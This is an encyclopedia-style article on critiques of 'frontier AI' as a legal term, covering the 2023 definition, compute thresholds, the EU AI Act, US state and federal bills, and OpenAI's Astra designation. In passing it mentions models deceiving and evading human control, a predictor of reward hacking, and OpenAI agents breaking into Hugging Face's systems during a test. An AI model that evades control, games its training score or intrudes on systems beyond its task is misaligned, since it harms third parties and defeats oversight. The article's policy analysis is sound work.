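# Critiques of "frontier AI" as a regulatory term

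## What "frontier AI" means and how it entered law

"Frontier AI" is a term in AI policy for the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Twenty-four researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes argued in July 2023 that governments should write rules specifically for these models. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the idea in statutes on "frontier models", and a bipartisan bill is before the US House of Representatives. The European Union regulates an overlapping group of models under a different name.

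Some critics call the definition of "frontier AI" circular, or object that what it covers changes whenever the technology improves. Others say that the quantity the laws measure is a poor guide to danger, that it is unclear which firms the term covers, or that the word "frontier" steers regulators toward speculative risks. Nearly all of these complaints depend on the exact wording of the 2023 definition and on how much of it legislators kept.

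### The vocabulary

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, built their definition on the older term "foundation model", which means a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, describes how companies make a language model of this kind in two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text. The next word in the text is the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. Most of the model's core abilities form in this phase. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on smaller, curated sets of examples to suit it to particular tasks and shape its behaviour. The UK paper excludes narrow systems such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the image generator DALL·E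 3, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures but cannot write an essay or a computer program.

Many writers use "general-purpose AI model" to mean the same thing as "foundation model." Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that "foundation" emphasizes a model's place in the supply chain, underneath other companies' products, while "general-purpose" emphasizes the breadth of what it can do. Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose" because EU legislators were already using it and the paper was about a narrower class of models.

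A "dangerous capability" is an ability of a model that could cause severe harm to public safety. The 2023 proposal gives four examples: enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each recipient, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception. The proposal acknowledges that it cannot say where "dangerous" begins, but it illustrates the scale with cases from biology. It rates a chatbot that answers school-level biology questions as posing no severe risk. It treats the risk as significantly uncertain for an assistant that reads the scientific literature as well as a person does but has no new ideas. It sees both safe uses and severe risks in an assistant that helps develop vaccines, which without safeguards might also predict which forms of a pathogen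 would escape vaccine immunity. Its most extreme case is an assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture by itself.

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs while training a model. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, compares the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. It is a total, not a speed, and policy writers call a model's total its training compute. American law repeatedly uses the figure 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many; ten thousand such chips working together would take just under four months. Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the computing alone for a training run of that size would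 cost close to $100 million or more. The European figure, 10^25, is a tenth as large.

### The definition of 2023 and its four elements

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) defines frontier AI models in its abstract as "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities", where those capabilities are great enough to create "severe risks to public safety". It proposes the category so that governments can set safety standards for these models, require registration and reporting, and enforce the rules, possibly by requiring licences to deploy or even develop a model. The paper also concedes that its definition is too imprecise for regulatory use.

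"Highly capable" is the least developed of the definition's four elements. The paper gives no test score or list of skills that would settle whether a model qualifies. The closest it comes to a measure is a comparison with existing models. It suggests that regulators could start with foundation models that advance the state of the art, and could look for them among training runs that use a very large amount of computation. It says regulators should refine this approach over time, since good data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model.

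The second element, "foundation model", excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. The paper cites a case in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules, and it returned over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper argues that more targeted law can deal with such tools because their builders intend the harm or can at least foresee it. A foundation model that someone could fine-tune to pose a severe danger in one narrow field still counts as frontier AI.

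The definition covers models that "could possess" dangerous capabilities, not only those that do, because many of the proposed practices, such as risk assessment before training, have to begin before anyone knows what the finished model can do. According to the paper, no foundation model then in use appeared to have capabilities that severe, but regulators should assume that the next generation might.

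How likely the danger has to be is less clear, because the paper's wording varies. The abstract requires only that a model "could" have dangerous capabilities. The appendix on legal drafting requires "good reason to believe" that it could, a higher bar that would presumably exclude many models. Some of the authors preferred to leave danger out of the definition and refer to development that pushes at the frontier of capabilities, because a test of danger requires someone to assess the danger before knowing whether the rule applies.

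The last element, "dangerous capabilities", ties the category to its purpose, and the qualifier about severe risks sets how grave the danger must be. The authors meant significant physical harm, or the disruption of key societal functions on a global scale, through misuse or accident. They described two ways of turning this into law. An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as circumstances change, though the list might grow until it overburdens developers. Or a legislature could name the factors that a regulator must weigh, such as the scale and probability of the harm. The authors expected such factors to be exceedingly difficult and contentious to estimate.

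### Danger or rank

Other definitions from 2023 do not use danger as a criterion. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), as quoted by Schuett, requires a frontier model to be "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and to differ from other models in its scale, its design or its resulting mix of capabilities and behaviours. The UK government defined the term for its summit as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, reserved the term for large-scale models that go beyond the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks.

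The definitions fall into two families. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI by the harm a model might do, while the others define it by how a model ranks against other models. If the best model in the world were harmless, it would be frontier AI by rank, but no model would be frontier AI by danger. If a model could help a novice make a nerve agent and twenty better models then overtook it, it would no longer be frontier AI by rank, but it would remain so by danger for as long as that ability could do severe harm. Schuett, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, calls the definitions similar. In 2023 the difference mattered little, because the only models that could plausibly have been dangerous were also the highest ranked.

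Definitions by rank also differ from one another. The Forum's definition requires a model to exceed the best one now on the market, so the current leader does not qualify and only a successor could. The British definition includes the current leader and any model that equals it. Shevlane and colleagues include models slightly behind the leaders if there is something new about them. Everyday usage also defines the term by rank. Sexton, writing in May 2026, defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable "at a given time" and names seven, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

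### From the proposal to statute

Danger and rank are both hard to write into a statute, so most legislators used an alternative that the appendix to the 2023 proposal had already described. Anderljung and colleagues wrote there that one simple approach would be to treat any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of computation as potentially dangerous, and they gave 10^26 FLOP as an example. Three months later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same figure. No model on the market had crossed it at the time, according to Maldonado's article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The figure also appears in later American texts, including the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat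 Lori Trahan.

| Instrument | Date | Term | Test for coverage | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | October 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | Broadly trained model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security; interim reporting line at 10^26 operations | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
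| SB 1047 (California) | Passed August 2024 | Covered model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing cost, with a separate rule for fine-tuned versions | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Capabilities on a level with the most advanced models; a presumption above 10^25 FLOP, which developers can rebut; the Commission can also designate models below that line | In force; duties for these models began in August 2025 |
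| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 2025 | Frontier model | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations; strictest duties only above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Frontier model | California's wording since the amendments, which removed a $100 million cost floor and the coverage of distilled models | Law; takes effect in January 2027 |
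| SB 315 (Illinois) | 2026 | Frontier model | Matches California's | Law |
| Great American AI Act draft, then FRONTIER Act (US House) | Draft June 2026, bill July 2026 | Frontier model | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; duties rise with the size of the company | Pending; a rewrite is under way |

The American statutes keep one of the four elements, "foundation model", almost unchanged. The House draft defines it as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A single number replaces the other three elements. Danger no longer determines which models the laws cover, but it is still part of the duties they place on the developers of those models.

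Under the House draft, a developer's safety framework must address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about because the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Three of the four examples from 2023 are recognisable in this list, but the fourth, persuasive disinformation, is absent.

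The EU combines definition by danger with definition by rank. Its category is called "systemic risk", but the Act decides which models belong in it by comparing their capabilities with those of the most advanced models. Exceeding the FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model qualifies. Of the texts in the table, Biden's executive order came closest to the 2023 wording. Its phrase "could easily be modified" serves roughly the same purpose as "could possess" in Anderljung and colleagues' definition.

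The federal bill is still unsettled. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In November, Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the full text was not yet out. House Republicans hope to pass the bill before a Democratic majority takes over on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The state definitions stand in the meantime. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year were an executive order,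 a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

### A yardstick for legal definitions

Anderljung and colleagues cite a checklist from an earlier work for judging wordings like these as legal definitions. A definition should not be over-inclusive, covering cases that the rule's purpose does not require, or under-inclusive, missing cases that it does require. It should be precise enough to show clearly whether a particular case falls under it, and people without expert knowledge should be able, at least in principle, to understand and apply it. It should also be practicable, so that deciding a concrete case takes little effort, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. Because their rules would reach into development, Anderljung and colleagues add that a company should be able to tell before it trains a model whether the rule will cover that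 model.

No wording is likely to do well on every criterion. "Could possess dangerous capabilities" fits the purpose of the rule closely and adapts to any technology, but it is hard to apply, and before training nobody can be very confident about the result. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is precise and practicable, since developers plan their computation in advance, if only for financial reasons, but it stays fixed when algorithms improve. Anderljung and colleagues expected any definition to err toward covering too much, so they asked for broad, clear exemptions for models with no reasonable probability of dangerous capabilities, to avoid leaving small and academic developers in doubt. They suggested the same 10^26 FLOP threshold for a first exemption.

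## The charge that the definition is circular

Anderljung and colleagues added a test to the checklist for legal definitions, which is that a company should be able to tell whether a rule will cover a model before training it. Their own wording does badly on that test, and the complaint about circularity starts there. "Circular" can mean three things, listed here from the strongest complaint to the weakest: that a developer has to do what the rules demand in order to learn whether they apply; that "could possess dangerous capabilities" is true of nearly every model, so the phrase doesn't distinguish frontier models from others; or that legal terms are defined in terms of each other, which fits the European wording better than the American.

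### Doing the duty to find out whether it applies

The procedural charge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model falls under the rules only if it could possess capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks.
2. Nobody can tell whether a model could possess such capabilities without assessing it.
3. Assessing models for such capabilities is one of the main duties that the rules impose.
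4. Therefore a developer must perform the duty to find out whether it has the duty.

Anderljung and colleagues concede most of this, and their section on uncertainties calls the need for a prior assessment the most notable drawback of their definition. Some of them preferred a definition that leaves out danger, and one option was to cover models that use more training compute than the systems already deployed. A developer can check this by comparing two numbers, so the definition would not be circular, but it would also cover a very large model that everyone has good reason to think harmless.

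The charge is logically weaker than its name suggests, because the definition of frontier AI does not mention regulation and so does not presuppose itself. Many ordinary laws also require people to assess whether they are covered. People have to work out their income to learn whether they must file a tax return, and few people object, because adding up income takes less effort than completing the return. The conclusion is a serious objection only if the assessment in premise 2 is as demanding as the assessment in premise 3.

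Showing that a model is exempt could itself require heavy testing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring how much a model improves people's performance at harmful tasks, says that a large study with human subjects takes months to plan, run and analyse, while new models arrive week to week. A developer that had to run such a study to qualify would gain very little from the exemption. If the law covers only models that there is "good reason to believe" could be dangerous, as in the 2023 appendix, developers also have an incentive not to test for danger, because testing could produce such a reason.

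### How much "could" leaves out

"Could" can describe a model or what people know about it. Biden's executive order used the word in the first sense, to cover models that someone could easily modify to perform well at dangerous tasks. Anderljung and colleagues rely more on the second, because they argue for covering the next generation of models on the grounds that nobody can predict which ones will be dangerous. In that sense, a model "could" be dangerous as long as nobody knows that it isn't, so the less people know, the more models the category covers.

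Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but it cannot show that a model is harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the worst harm a model could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company decides when a model needs extra safeguards, likewise treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model.

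An early version of California's SB 1047 turned this into a legal standard. According to the California Senate's *SB 1047* analysis, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing a margin for safety. Since no test can fully exclude that possibility, how strict the standard was depended on how a court or an agency would read "reasonably".

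Even so, "could" excludes many older models, which years of public use have shown to lack dangerous capabilities. The 2023 paper also proposes exempting models with "no reasonable probability" of such capabilities. This suggests that "could" was meant to imply a reasonable probability, but the paper doesn't specify whether that means one chance in twenty or one in a thousand. OpenAI's framework has the same gap. It applies to any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases. A company can operate that way, but a statute with penalties needs either a clearer line or a regulator with the authority to decide.

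The charge against "could" is also in tension with the procedural charge. If the word covers every new foundation model, no developer needs an assessment to learn that the rules apply, so the definition is no longer circular. Narrowing the word means specifying which models are excluded, which makes an assessment necessary again.

### "Systemic risk" and "high-impact capabilities"

The verbal charge is easiest to test on the EU AI Act, because its category rests on two terms that refer to AI models' capabilities. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines both. "Systemic risk" is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to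 spread at scale across the value chain. "High-impact capabilities" are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

A simple check for circularity is to put one definition inside the other. Systemic risk then becomes a risk specific to capabilities at least as great as those of the most advanced models, with the effects on the market listed above. The phrase "systemic risk" no longer appears anywhere in its own definition. High-impact capabilities are a matter of comparison with other models and do not involve risk at all. The dependence runs in one direction, so there is no circle. ("Most advanced" is a standard that moves as models improve, which is a different complaint.)

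The class is named for systemic risk, but a model usually enters it because of how its capabilities rank against those of other models, and *Article 51* does not require a separate finding that the model poses such a risk. The Act's drafters assumed that advanced capabilities predict systemic risk, a factual claim that could turn out to be wrong. A recital, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

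Under the EU AI Act, a company that notifies the Commission of a highly capable model may argue that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting a systemic risk, and the Commission must then weigh the argument (EY 2025). If "highly capable" and "presenting a systemic risk" meant the same thing, this argument would contradict itself and could never succeed.

The 2023 proposal comes closer to being circular than the European law does. Anderljung and colleagues describe frontier models as those with "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, which in one place means capabilities advanced enough to warrant regulation. On that reading, governments should regulate the models that are dangerous enough to regulate, which is true but doesn't help identify those models. In the appendix, however, Anderljung and colleagues say they want to cover models that could cause "such serious harms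 that ex post remedies will be insufficient", meaning harms that a lawsuit or a fine afterwards cannot put right. Someone can apply that standard without first deciding what to regulate, even if applying it is hard.

### Three wishes that conflict

Appendix A also explains why the procedural problem is hard to solve. Anderljung and colleagues want the rules to cover only models that there is good reason to consider dangerous, and they want developers to know before training whether a model is covered. But they acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous and reliable way to tell before training whether a model will turn out to have dangerous capabilities.

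A legislature has to either drop the narrow scope and cover every model above a certain size, or stop deciding in advance which models are covered and instead test them once they are finished. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the second option still allows regulation between the end of training and release but makes it difficult to regulate development. That drawback is more serious than it looked in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late, because the harm came from the developer's own testing.

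The paper illustrates the difficulty with two models, A and B, where A used more computation but B has a new and more efficient algorithm. To use invented numbers, suppose A took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and extensive testing found nothing dangerous. A developer now plans B, which will take 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter as much. If the new algorithm is three times as efficient, B is equivalent to a 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP run with the old algorithm and should be weaker than A. If it is four times as efficient, the two models should be equally capable. If it is five times as efficient, B is equivalent to a 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP run and should be stronger than A.

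B's status depends on a multiplier that nobody has yet measured at full scale. The developer can estimate it from small trial runs, as the 2023 paper recommends, but the estimate has to hold at a much larger scale. Even an accurate multiplier describes only overall performance, so B might be weaker than A on average but still better at finding flaws in software.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP excludes model B, but the phrase "could possess" includes it because nobody knows enough to rule it out. Whether there is "good reason to believe" depends on who sees the trial runs and what they conclude from them, and the paper warns that such information may be highly sensitive and hard to interpret.

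### Predicting capabilities before training

The conflict would go away if researchers could predict a model's capabilities. In 2023 they could forecast only its loss, the average error at predicting the next word, from the size of the training run. Anderljung and colleagues called loss an unreliable guide to performance on individual tasks, because performance on some tasks gets worse with scale before it gets better, and some abilities seem to arrive suddenly. Other researchers had argued that the sudden arrivals were a "mirage" produced by all-or-nothing scoring, and that a measure giving partial credit would show steady improvement. Anderljung and colleagues answered that all-or-nothing success is often what matters, and that nobody knows in advance which partial-credit measure will track it. This seems right for dangerous capabilities, since an exploit, for example, either works or doesn't.

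Newer work has made capabilities somewhat easier to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites findings that, under controlled conditions, accuracy on particular tasks often follows a simple power law in training compute, so accuracy can be forecast from compute. The same paper warns that post-training, the stage after the model has learned to predict text, can shift performance substantially with no change in the compute used before it, and a forecast based on the pre-training plan misses that shift.

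*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) makes the bolder claim that one can predict when during training an ability will appear. Its most persuasive evidence is a blind test. The researchers fixed their forecasting rule, then applied it once to ten new runs of a wider model on sparser data than any the rule had been applied to before. In all ten, the ability appeared within the forecast interval. To count false alarms, they also built runs in which the ability could not develop because they had removed the necessary data or part of the architecture. This is much better practice than finding a pattern after the fact. But a rule with a true success rate of only 74 percent would still get ten out of ten about one time in twenty, and a new configuration of a known kind of model is an easier test than a new algorithm.

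*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes overall loss as predictable before training, but says that extrapolation fails for individual capabilities. It reports a model that uses diagnostics from training to predict later reward hacking, in which an AI system games the score it is trained on. The model's ROC-AUC was 0.82, which means that it correctly ranks a case that goes on to hack above one that does not 82 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to decide where to look more closely, but not to exempt anyone.

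These methods help most during training, or when a new model closely resembles earlier ones. A regulator could use them to decide when to interrupt a run and test the model. But B differs from its predecessors in exactly what the forecasts hold constant, so the 2023 admission still applies to it.

### A cheap screen before the full assessment

The usual way to avoid the procedural circle is to split the assessment in two. A quick test decides whether a model is in scope, and only models in scope get the expensive examination. This addresses the argument's weakest point, because premises 2 and 3 no longer refer to the same assessment. Most legislators use training compute as the quick test, so the procedural charge does not apply to the American statutes, though they may have other faults.

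Screens based on capabilities also exist. In OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations" with a score, fixed beforehand, that signals possible danger. If the Safety Advisory Group needs more evidence, it can call for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes something similar with a formula. Researchers would measure how much older models helped people with a harmful task, and fit those results to the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks:

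U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the harmful uplift, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the weight for that score, estimated from the earlier trials. A new model's scores are then used to forecast U. If the forecast passes a set limit, a full human trial follows; otherwise, there are occasional spot checks. Under the proposal, the weights can differ by field, because benchmarks that predict biological risk may be poor predictors of cyberattack risk.

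Both screens need a finished or half-finished model to test, so neither can classify a model before training. They also depend heavily on where the cutoff is set. If an evaluation score can only be a lower bound on capability, the regulator has to set the cutoff well below the level that worries it and accept many false alarms. That is reasonable when the next step is a few days of testing. If failing the screen meant a year's delay, critics would object to the cutoff as they did to the word "could".

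### Exempting models weaker than a safe one

Another reply directly addresses the breadth of "could". Anderljung and colleagues suggest exempting any model that should perform worse than the most capable models already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. This sets a minimum capability for models that "could" be dangerous, which rises as regulators learn more. It also helps answer the procedural charge, since a developer can rely on an assessment that someone else has already carried out.

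California nearly enacted a rule of this kind, the "limited duty exemption" in an early version of SB 1047. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a developer could claim the exemption before training by arguing that the planned model would be strictly weaker than an existing one. The existing model had to either hold the exemption itself or fall outside the bill and "manifestly" lack hazardous capabilities. Most developers would have had little to do, and testing would have fallen to the few trying to surpass the best safe model. Committee amendments removed the exemption, according to the California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought this was a mistake because the exemption had done an excellent job of protecting harmless models from being caught by accident.

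The EU has a version of this baseline in force. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI, uses the term "safe reference model". A model can qualify if it has gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report. The developer of a newer model that is "similarly safe or safer" need not publish a summary of its safety report and, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, may skip the independent external evaluation. The newer model is still classed as having systemic risk, so the baseline reduces its developer's duties but does not remove the model from the category.

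The code also has a questionable shortcut. A model can serve as a reference model without passing the full assessment if it was on the market before the code's safety chapter came out in July 2025. The signatory must still have good visibility into the model, and other conditions apply, but the date by itself is not evidence of safety.

The baseline fails for Model B, which uses less computation than A, because nobody knows whether B is "strictly weaker." The 2023 proposal acknowledges this and concludes that B may be risky merely because it is different, unless the regulator can separate trivial changes from dangerous ones. The phrase "shown to be safe" is also stronger than the tests can support. The baseline works well for models that are clearly weaker, such as a compressed copy of a model that has already passed. OpenAI applies it to such models, ordinarily requiring no further safety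 measures for a distilled or fine-tuned version of a model below its "High" danger threshold unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

### Treating new models like new chemicals

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a third approach, an "epistemic" definition, which sorts models by how well regulators understand them. The precedent is the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which the paper says prohibits manufacturing any "new chemical substance" without a licence. "Licence" is a little loose, since the Act works through advance notice and review. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of the substances that companies make or have made in the United States, and anything missing from the list is new by definition. Checking the list is enough to tell whether the procedure applies, without deciding whether the substance is dangerous.

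For AI, this answers the procedural charge more completely than the other replies do. A model is in scope because it is unexamined, so the developer needs no assessment to find out whether it is covered. The vague "could" also becomes useful. If it means "for all anyone knows", the law can make that explicit and release models from the category as regulators become familiar with them. The definition by Shevlane and colleagues partly reflects this approach, because it depends on whether a model differs from others in scale, design or behaviour. The paper also suggests that the 10^26 figure was chosen partly to reach unfamiliar models, since the most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less.

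The comparison with chemicals is weakest on what counts as new. Two laboratories can compare structures to agree on whether they have the same chemical, but the *Code of Practice for GPAI* mentions versions of a single model with different fine-tuning, tools and safeguards. If every version counts as new, the regulator will have too many to assess, but if none does, a developer can add a great deal of capability to an existing model without it counting as new. The paper accepts that an epistemic definition would probably need either a proxy for the unknown or a regulator with a set procedure for classifying models.

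Familiar things can also be dangerous, and the chemical list itself includes potentially dangerous substances. If regulators studied a model thoroughly and found that it could design a pathogen, the model would no longer be unknown. A rule that covered only unknown models would stop applying to it just when regulators had found the danger, so a law of this kind needs a second rule for dangers that people already understand.

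### Astra and "cannot rule out"

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the word "could" to a real model. Under its framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development and later released as GPT-6 Astra. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and expert judgement.

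OpenAI immediately had to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and begin monitoring every use of the model in which it could act through software tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. Eleven days later, many of the paused tasks were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also said that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The doubt about Astra did not cause all of the slowdown, because OpenAI had already paused other work after the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

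In the fuller assessment, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). It was the first model to receive that label, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported, and OpenAI limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

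Despite the procedural circle, a short assessment triggered the first duties and a longer one settled the designation 25 days later. "Cannot rule out" was also not true of every model, because OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and placed it at the lower "High" level. The phrase was usable because it came with a fairly specific description of the danger and a first set of duties that the company could bear while it kept testing.

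A legislature should be careful about copying this arrangement, however. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results, and the news reports rely largely on its own account. One correct suspicion also doesn't show how many harmless models the same standard would delay. And the process began with a model that already existed. If the law had required a decision before training, OpenAI would have had no exploit chains or test scores to go on, only its plans for Astra and the record of earlier models.

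## Definitions that move with the frontier and definitions that stay fixed

When OpenAI rated Astra a Critical cyber risk in September 2026, the older GPT-5.6 Sol became the company's second-best model, though it could still do everything it had done in August. Whether Sol still counted as frontier AI depends on whether the definition compares models with each other or with a fixed standard.

A relative definition covers a model whose capabilities come within some margin of the best models of the time. A fixed definition covers a model that meets a standard which doesn't change as other models improve. That standard can be a quantity of computation, such as 10^26 FLOP, or a level of performance, such as a score on a particular test. In symbols, let c be a model's capability and F(t) the capability of the best model at time t. A relative definition then covers every model for which c ≥ F(t)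 − k, where k is the margin, and a fixed definition covers every model for which c ≥ C, where C is constant. (A single number for capability is a simplification, since models are good at different things.)

Suppose, for illustration, that a relative definition covers models within 5 points of the best score, and that the best score rises by 10 points a year. A model that leads at release leaves the category six months later, although it has not changed. Under a fixed definition, it stays in the category permanently, as does every later model that is at least as capable, so the category only grows.

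The threshold that matters for safety is the capability at which a model can do severe harm given society's defences at the time, and neither kind of definition measures it directly. A relative definition tracks this threshold only if the threshold rises as fast as the best models improve, and a fixed definition tracks it only if the threshold stays constant.

The category defined by a fixed threshold is already growing. Maldonado writes that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, and cites a projection by the research organisation Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that figure by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with the number nearly doubling each year. Maldonado objects that the threshold was meant to cover a handful of systems.

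A large number of covered models doesn't by itself prove that the threshold is in the wrong place. If 200 models could each help a novice make a nerve agent, a law aimed at that danger should cover all 200. Growth in the number is a problem if most of the added models are harmless, or if the regulator cannot supervise so many. Maldonado wants to limit the category to the "relatively small number" of models that warrant exceptional rules, but the number of dangerous models may not stay small.

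### What "today" means in the British definition

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration uses the British test of matching or exceeding "today's most advanced models" but gives no date for "today", which could mean November 2023, when the delegates met, or the day someone applies the definition.

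If "today" means November 2023, the bar stays at the level of the models that then powered ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gives as examples. In late 2026 the category would still include those models, along with all seven models that Sexton named as leaders in May, most of their recent predecessors, and many cheaper models from developers not considered leaders.

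If "today" means the day the definition is applied, the category in late 2026 includes only GPT-6 Astra and the few models that can match it. The models of 2023 stopped qualifying long ago, and Sol probably doesn't qualify either, because Astra did far better at exploiting recent browser flaws.

British officials seem to have expected the category to change. GO-Science (2023), the government's science office, wrote that "as of October 2023" the definition mainly covered foundation models built on transformers, the standard design for language models. The discussion paper adds that future frontier systems might use a different technology. But both readings of the definition allow new models to join the category. They differ only over whether old models leave, which neither passage mentions. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit, and the text doesn't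 show whether "today" then meant the date of the summit or the date New Zealand joined.

The wording was unclear even in 2023. In a paper for the same summit, the Australian Gradient Institute (2023) said ChatGPT was not frontier AI, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lacked the capabilities of the most advanced models "in existence". The British discussion paper gave the models behind ChatGPT as its first example of frontier AI. They could both be right if the Gradient Institute was counting unreleased models and the British government was not. That ambiguity would cause more trouble now. OpenAI was testing Astra internally before the public could use it, and if the frontier includes unreleased models, only their developers know how capable a model must be to qualify.

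None of this did much harm in a diplomatic declaration, which imposes no penalties. A court applying the same words in a statute would have to choose a date and decide which models to compare.

### A definition that finished models cannot meet

OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), a joint announcement by the Forum's founding companies, defines frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Only a successor to the current leader could meet this definition. Read literally, the definition excludes even that successor once it is finished, because it is then the most advanced existing model and cannot exceed its own capabilities.

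The Frontier Model Forum offered membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models, but by its own definition no organisation could deploy one, because a deployed model is an existing model and cannot exceed existing capabilities. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) paraphrased the definition as models "which are being developed and will exceed existing model capabilities", which fits "develop" but not "deploy".

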